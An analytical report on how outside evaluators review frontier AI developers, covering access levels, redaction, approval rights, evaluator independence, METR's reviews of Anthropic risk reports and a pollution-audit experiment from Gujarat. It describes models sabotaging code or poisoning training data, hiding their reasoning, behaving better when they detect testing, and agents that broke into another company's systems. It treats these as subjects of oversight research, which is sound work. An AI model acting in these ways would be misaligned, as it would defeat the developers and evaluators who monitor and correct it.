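| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: see all of them and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

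If this reading is right, a developer could offer only prompts and outputs and still call the access appropriate under the Code. The advice on when each level might suit is also circular, because someone has to decide that a new model is only a minor update before the evaluator arrives, and the evaluator is partly there to find out whether it is. A developer that wrongly thinks its model is low-risk would give the evaluator the level of access least likely to reveal the mistake.

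Developers have a legitimate security reason to limit evaluators' access. Grey-box access can include *log-probabilities*, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. These make measurements more precise, but Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could also use them to work out the model's size and architecture. They think developers can probably manage such risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and records of who opened which file.

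They also treat time as part of access. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations exceed 20 working days. More time lets an evaluator fix a faulty test and rerun it, which helps avoid both false alarms and missed dangers.

The levels describe access for testing what a model can do. An evaluator that wants to know how a company behaves also needs access to its documents and staff. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic went much further on 15 October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware,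 office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The French technology site Clubic adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture when the issue justifies it, after internal approval.

OpenAI's assessors also get valuable material, which ITPro reported includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models from different stages of training. But OpenAI decides which items each assessor needs. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI has to approve those employees in advance, although it said that assessors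 can ask to speak to others. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an assessor can study the approved material in depth and still have little chance of finding something that nobody thought to approve.

Anthropic and OpenAI have different defaults for access. METR's staff at Anthropic may see whatever a colleague in risk assessment would see, except for items on an exclusion list, which is close to what evaluators requested in their letter. OpenAI's assessors see only what is on a list of permitted material, which is closer to the Frontier Model Forum's principle of "only the minimum information necessary". That principle is standard in security, but it works badly for investigators, who often can't tell what they need until they have seen it.

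The investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, shows the difficulty. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reported that they spent six days there over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. But gaps in transcripts are fairly easy to notice, whereas evaluators would have no similar sign that a memo was missing if nobody had mentioned it.

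### Confidentiality

An evaluator with deep access will learn things it must not disclose, such as how to get around a model's safeguards. It may also be easier to steal from than the developer. According to METR's list of updates, attackers stole one of its keys to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its computer systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Even so, a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target. Developers can therefore reasonably require assessors to prove they can protect information before receiving it, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

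The evaluator needs a narrow definition of what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly ask this of the firms they work with, but those firms are usually hired to provide a service, whereas an evaluator is there to inform the public. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learns inside the company, the clause in effect lets the developer veto the report.

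Information from conversations with employees is the hardest case. Apollo may not publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. The engineer may be mistaken, so it is fair to require confirmation, and Apollo can check the logs. If the logs are inconclusive, Apollo has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But asking reveals that somebody mentioned the weekend, which few people may have known about. An engineer who realises this may prefer not to tell Apollo.

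### Redaction

*Redaction* is the removal of information from a report before publication, at the developer's request or by agreement. Developers need some right to it, since a full report on a safeguard's weaknesses could serve as instructions for bypassing it. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and a reason for concern. If a new training method made a model more capable but also taught it to hide its reasoning, competitors and the public would both want to know about it.

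Under the evaluators' letter, redaction would be time-limited and would protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's agreement with METR similarly lets Anthropic require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. According to the version of Anthropic's post that Infobae quotes, METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redaction of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

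That last right is probably the most useful one for readers. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, but readers who know only that something was removed still need an evaluator who has read it to tell them whether it was a password or the main reason for doubt.

METR (2026) did something like this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It counted five redactions and gave the stated reason for each. Four were for intellectual property, though METR said that one of these contained none and was actually commercially sensitive. It thought that disclosing any of the five would have done Anthropic some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them. The mislabelled redaction was apparently harmless, but accepting "commercially sensitive" as a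 reason to redact is dangerous, because almost any adverse finding about a company's main product would fit it.

### Approval before publication

A developer with the right to approve an evaluator's report can block the whole report, not just redact passages. Reuters reported in October 2026, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. As recently as 5 October, both wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

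Anthropic replied that the anonymous sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports and normally redacted confidential information. Anthropic's reply therefore confirms the account for new evaluators, while OpenAI's leaves open how much it could remove as confidential.

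On 15 October, a few days after that report, Anthropic announced three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with the access Anthropic chooses to give | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None |
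| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic starts newcomers lower down because it needs to see whether they can keep a secret and have the skills and resources for the work. That is a sensible reason to limit access, but a weaker one to require approval before publication, because a right to redact would protect the secrets just as well. Approval might also catch an inexperienced evaluator's mistakes, but a right to comment would usually be enough for that.

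Requiring a developer's approval before publication can mislead readers even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators review the same developer and four find serious problems. If the developer approves all six favourable reports but only one of the others, 86% of the published reports are favourable, compared with 60% of all the reports. Each published report is accurate, so no reader could discover the problem by studying them.

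Announcing a review publicly is a partial remedy. Anthropic has announced that SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August risk report, so people will probably ask questions if no review appears. Anthropic could go further by letting first-tier evaluators say publicly that it had refused approval.

The tiers also give evaluators a reason to please Anthropic, which says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Evaluators in the first tier have the most to gain from Anthropic's good opinion, and they are also the least free to criticise it. Published criteria for promotion, limited to matters such as security and competence, would reduce the problem. SecureBio could cite them if it wrote a harsh report and was not promoted.

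OpenAI's agreements also contain restrictions. For instance, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may worry about revealing its plans to competitors, but a company's most capable model is often unreleased, so the public may learn nothing from Transluce's work on it.

### Work for rivals

Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, perhaps without meaning to, because someone who has seen which training method worked at one company can't forget it at the next. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included banning evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once and having the developer's employees watch them work.

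Both measures have serious drawbacks. An evaluator that may serve only one developer cannot turn to the others for work, so losing its one client becomes much more damaging. In the terms of the earlier constructed example, incumbency value rises. The public also loses an evaluator that could apply the same tests to several companies and compare them. An observer in the room would make it harder for staff to speak frankly, and the evaluators' letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations.

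A restriction on individuals does less damage than one on the whole organisation. Only the six people on METR's embedded team at Anthropic can see the material from that work, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot. This meant METR could also agree to assess OpenAI's models a month later. However, METR's best-informed people can't ask most of their colleagues for a second opinion. Anthropic also withholds model architecture, citing the risk of leaks to other companies, so METR's work with other clients reduces its access too.

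Staff moves between an evaluator and the developer it examines deserve as much attention. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. A staff member who has just received an offer from the developer may have more at stake personally than the evaluator does as an organisation, and a rule against working for rivals won't prevent that.

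### Protection from retaliation

In their letter, the evaluators ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits over unflattering conclusions, and for funding that would continue despite such conclusions. But the simplest way to retaliate is to quietly decline to renew the agreement.

Developers can fairly reply that they need to be able to remove an evaluator who leaks secrets or does poor work. A contract could allow for this by guaranteeing access for a fixed period or a set number of models, listing the grounds for ending it early, and letting the evaluator publish the developer's reasons. The evaluator would have little to fear for most of the term, but the pressure would return as renewal approached. Anthropic admits that its comparison of its own arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks is imperfect, and one large difference is that a bank can't decide to stop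 having an examiner.

Employees who help an evaluator may face more direct risks. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job", and that he believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

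Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

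OpenAI gives a very different account. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They gave no details, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

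Outsiders can't settle this dispute. OpenAI may have evidence about named people that it can't fairly publish, and the researchers may be right that it has none that would justify dismissal. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. An engineer who doesn't know why her colleagues were dismissed can't be sure how to avoid the same outcome, so her safest course is to tell evaluators less. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. That claim is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute, though one would expect such fear.

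A clear written rule would help both sides. Anthropic has told its staff they may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the listed exclusions. An employee can follow that rule, and a company can enforce it without seeming to punish candour. OpenAI's approved lists are also clear, but they protect employees mainly by keeping them from talking to the evaluator. If somebody who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that person.

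In its statement on the dismissals, OpenAI also promised to announce contracts with outside assessors in the coming weeks, and did so on 16 November. All three former employees said the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. The former employees are hardly neutral, but the terms support their criticism. OpenAI's programme is still a real improvement on a few days of prompting a model from outside, and no law required it.

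### Terms to check before relying on a report

ISED, Canada's innovation department, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and let readers assess the limits of their work. A report that follows this advice should answer the questions below. If it leaves one unanswered, the cautious assumption is that the developer kept the power that question concerns.

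- Who chose the question, and did the evaluator ask to examine anything that the developer refused?
- Which version of the model did the evaluator test, for how many days, and could it look for internal records that nobody had offered?
- Could it talk to employees privately, without the developer's approval?
- What could the developer remove from the report, and could the evaluator say whether the removals affected its conclusions?
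- Could the developer have stopped publication altogether?
- Was the evaluator, or anyone on its team, hoping for more access, more work or a job from the developer?
- When does the access end, and can the developer end it early without giving a reason?

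## Reaching and reporting an adverse finding

An evaluator that has access and the right to publish still has to decide when its doubts about a developer's claim amount to an adverse finding. METR has faced this decision five times with Anthropic's *risk reports*, in which Anthropic makes its case for how much danger its models pose. Each time, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But in May 2026 it found that Anthropic's argument did not establish that the risk was low, and in November it found that Anthropic's models might have passed a threshold that Anthropic said they had not reached.

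### The pilot review and its grades

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of *sabotage*, in which a model acts on its own against its developer's intentions and contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a hidden weakness in Anthropic's code or poison the training data of a later model. One of the argument's main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

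For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, another Anthropic team's critique of it and sample data from its tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny the items on an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that METR's reasoning depended on. One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing reasoning about deception. Evaluators read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and such a penalty could teach the model to leave out those signs without changing its behaviour.

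Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Readers of the published report could hardly have found this error, and the people who wrote it had apparently missed it too. METR tried to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had done only one interview when it wrote the review. It found no substantial inconsistency in that interview, which is only slightly reassuring.

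For each major claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It sorted its objections into three grades:

- *Minor*: very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- *Significant*: creates real uncertainty about some claim, but does not affect the key conclusion.
- *Critical*: likely to affect the key conclusion.

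METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. Its main objection was that a model might be able to pursue a simple bad aim without writing anything down, so harmless-looking reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. It also thought Opus 4 might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better than usual, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. METR graded both objections as significant, but it thought Opus 4 was too limited for them to change the conclusion.

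An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, which improved the risk report but kept readers from seeing how much the first version had needed fixing. METR gave the earlier counts in a footnote but did not list the issues.

### Two versions of one review

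METR solved this problem in March 2026, when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, and recommended the review of the original. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which objections Anthropic addressed. The developer still has a reason to fix its mistakes, but the first review keeps a record of them.

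The question was again whether the model's own misbehaviour could lead to a catastrophe. METR had the unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most concerned that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's tests for misalignment. METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that those tests had not caught, so they could well have missed more.

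METR also said its confidence was based partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence about the model, but it was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model.

### The May 2026 review

In its next review, METR examined a different part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic focused on AI research because it knew that field best and expected automation there to be an early sign of automation in other fields.

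Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests in this area for the results to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none of them thought so.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used the survey's questions and a confidential account of how Anthropic had followed them up. METR found several problems:

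- The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.
- Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with the employees who had given reassuring answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations.
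- The survey's introduction described it as a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could encourage reassuring answers.
- METR's own research on programmers had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.
- Even a perfect survey would have ruled out only full automation. If AI did all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate enormously.

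METR rated the main steps of the argument as follows:

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe through automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

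METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

METR again published two versions of its review. While checking the survey, it had learned that one of the five employees never directly gave an answer below 50%, so Anthropic's statement that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements in tools. It removed both objections from the updated review but kept its verdict, because the corrections would clarify the survey's results without making the survey more informative.

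### Rejecting an argument without a pass mark

METR had no standard for how much evidence a developer needs before it can call a risk very low. It could still reject Anthropic's argument by asking whether the evidence would have looked much the same if the conclusion were false.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 is close to automating AI research. If it isn't close, the survey would very probably come out reassuring, say with a chance of 95%. But because of the wording, the wide lowest answer and the selective follow-up, it might well come out reassuring even if the model were close, say with a chance of 80%. After seeing the survey, the reader should think the chance that the model is close is

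(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086

The survey has reduced the reader's estimate only from 10% to about 8.6%. Suppose the public then uses the model for months and nobody credibly reports that it has automated a field. If the chance of no such report is 98% when the model isn't close and 20% when it is, the estimate falls to about 2%, so most of the reduction comes from evidence that was not in Anthropic's argument.

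A reviewer does not need to decide what level of risk is acceptable to see that the survey achieved little. But to agree that the risk is very low, a reviewer needs some idea of what counts as very low, and METR's review gives no figure. In this respect, METR's criticism of the argument has a firmer basis than its agreement with the conclusion. A critic who thinks 2% is far too high could accept everything METR wrote about the survey and still disagree that the risk is very low.

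A verdict like METR's also doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6. The months of public use that helped persuade METR came after the release, so they can't justify it. METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information and might have graded some issues as critical. If METR had been advising on the release, those doubts would have been a reason to wait. But nobody had asked for its approval, and developers have no set rule to follow when a reviewer finds their argument inadequate.

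METR's grades partly hide how serious its verdict was. METR rejected the developer's argument but graded no issue as critical, because an issue is critical only if it is likely to affect the key conclusion, and METR believed that conclusion for other reasons. It would be clearer to give one grade to the developer's argument as presented and another to the conclusion in light of everything the reviewer knows.

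### The reviews of October and November 2026

METR had very different amounts of evidence when it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. They were examining a long chain of claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. METR's main worry in March was the same, though Anthropic may have identified the problem independently.

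thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised METR's verdict, apparently from this review, as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

A reviewer who has only the report can find gaps in the reasoning but can't easily discover that a stated fact is wrong. In the pilot, Anthropic corrected its answer about training pressure only after METR asked for details. The October reviewers could have missed a similar error in the August report, however carefully they read it.

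METR had much more to work with for its November review, which covered the August report's section on automated research. By then Anthropic had updated its threshold for this risk. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is now the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and that Anthropic plans to have better security and monitoring in place by the time it reaches that point. The new threshold is closer to the danger METR raised in May, when it objected that research could accelerate dramatically without full automation. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

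Over about 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic meant as an early warning.

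The estimates in METR's parallel report on the speed of Anthropic's research suggest why METR said "plausible". Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of two years of progress in one is also a factor of two, so the best guess is at that threshold and the range extends above and below it. The estimate is for October rather than July, and covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

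The result may also depend on how one reads the threshold. METR guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If only that part counts, a factor of 2 becomes about 1.8, just below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took a firmer view than the review. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

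Whether METR's verdict is adverse depends on who has the burden of proof. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models have crossed the threshold, which is an adverse finding if Anthropic must show that they are below it, but not if critics must show that they are above it. No standard assigns the burden. But the threshold is meant to give early warning, and waiting for proof of a crossing would delay that warning, which is a reason to put the burden on Anthropic.

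Anthropic did not contest the findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

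He also accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could help other companies speed up too. This is a reasonable concern, since METR itself was worried about the speed. But Rodriguez notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. In May, anyone could see that an answer of "less than 50%" does not mean "very low". The November finding matters more, but readers have to take much more of it on trust.

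### When evaluators worry about being invited back

An evaluator can be free to publish an adverse finding and still soften it. METR and Redwood Research disclosed in their August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, written after visits to OpenAI, that fear of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators had influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

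This is direct evidence that dependence on access can affect the wording of a report even when the developer makes no threat. The fear also extended to developers uninvolved in the incident, who could read the report and decide that inviting evaluators was a bad idea. An evaluator could therefore feel this pressure even if it never expected to work with OpenAI again.

The admission doesn't show that any finding was false, or how much the wording changed. Nor does it show that METR and Redwood are more lenient than evaluators who have admitted nothing and may feel the same pressure. The two organisations might also argue that some restraint serves the public, since a slightly milder report could lead to more evaluations and disclosure later. But that benefit may never come, and meanwhile a reader who wants to know what happened at OpenAI gets a less complete account. The evaluator also gains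 from the access, so it is badly placed to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about their internal use of AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

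METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the process. It was fairly reluctant to push back on redactions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Leaving them out could just be good editing, since a careful author cuts weak claims, but METR did not say whether it would also have cut equally weak claims that flattered a company.

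Any company could also have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the use of its information. If a company that expected an embarrassing result had withdrawn, readers of the report would have had no reason to suspect that it was missing. METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Readers can allow for these pressures by reading less into mild language and a lack of comparisons, rather than rejecting the reports. Evaluators who admit to the pressures could make the admission more useful by listing the claims they cut or softened out of concern for their relationship with the developer. A colleague who doesn't deal with the developer could check whether restoring those claims would change the conclusion, and the report could give the answer without revealing the claims.

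### What a report should disclose

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) proposes that every AI evaluation come with a structured account of its context. The account would cover who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who could review or challenge the results. Most of the existing reports examined in the paper left out important parts of this, such as conflicts of interest and the type of access. Canada's guidance makes transparency the default, so an evaluator needs a reason to leave any of this out.

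METR's reviews suggest what this would involve in practice:

- **Criteria and alternatives.** A verdict should come with its alternatives, like METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the November review, this would mean saying whether the whole speed-up counts towards the threshold or only the part due to AI.
- **Access refused or incomplete.** The evaluator should name what it asked for and did not get, and say which conclusions this weakens. In May, METR disclosed that it had seen only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees.
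- **Redactions.** The four tests that Anthropic asked METR to apply in the pilot are a good model. They covered the extent of the redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.
- **Payments and ties.** "We accept no payment" is incomplete if the evaluator receives something else of value, such as METR's free use of AI companies' models. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that METR relies on this for research and engineering as well as evaluations.
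- **Disagreements.** Chan and Huamani also mention disagreements within METR's team about the speed of Anthropic's research. A report should say what the disagreement was about and how far apart people were, because "plausible" could mean that everyone was unsure or that half the team was certain. It should also include the developer's objections and the evaluator's answers to them.
- **What the evaluator did not test.** METR's May review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, or the risk report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR also did not investigate in depth whether AI research really gives early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked the expertise.

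Another reason for openness, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can keep her working papers private because other accountants know roughly what she must have done, but an AI evaluator may have only just invented its method, and other researchers need to see that method to improve it.

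Disclosures also have to be easy to find. If an evaluator puts its limitations in an appendix, a journalist with an hour to write a story will probably report the verdict without them. Jurkovic and colleagues opened their October review by stating that they had relied on a single document and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Someone who read only the first two paragraphs would still know how much checking supported the verdict.

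## Deciding who appoints and pays the evaluator

Disclosing an evaluator's dependence on the developer lets readers discount its report, but does not reduce that dependence. A more direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the evaluator. The best evidence on whether this works comes from factories in western India, where researchers and a state regulator changed who appointed and paid the pollution auditors, then sent other people to measure the pollution again.

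### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose certification.

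*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

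The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery left about half of them under the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
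- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. If plants had been aiming for just under the limit, the back-check readings would have clustered there too, so Duflo and colleagues concluded that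 auditors were making numbers up. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The four changes together reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors.

Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new system. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's penalties probably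 explain this. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for being slightly over a limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, since back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors.

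### What carries over without a numerical limit

The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the back-checkers used the same technology and procedures as the auditors. If an auditor kept reporting 140 where the back-checkers kept finding 300, the regulator knew to doubt the auditor. Some AI evaluations could be checked this way. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's hacking tests on the same version of the model and see whether it got the same results. But if one evaluator judges the risk of sabotage "very low" and a second judges it "moderate", the second judgment is only another opinion. Judging by the ESG ratings, honest AI evaluators who choose their own criteria would probably fail many of one another's back-checks.

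Bonuses for accuracy carry over least well to a field with no evaluation standard. If nobody knows the right answer, an evaluator can earn the bonus only by agreeing with whoever rechecks its work. It therefore does best by guessing what a typical colleague would conclude, and it would lose money by reporting a danger that everybody else had missed.

Assignment and central payment don't need a numerical limit because they take away the audited party's power to reward a lenient report. In the earlier constructed example, cutting the chance of losing the client from 50% to 10% made the evaluator better off being candid than lenient, even when a lenient report was unlikely to be exposed. If assignment had that effect, half of the Gujarat remedy might be enough to change the evaluator's incentives.

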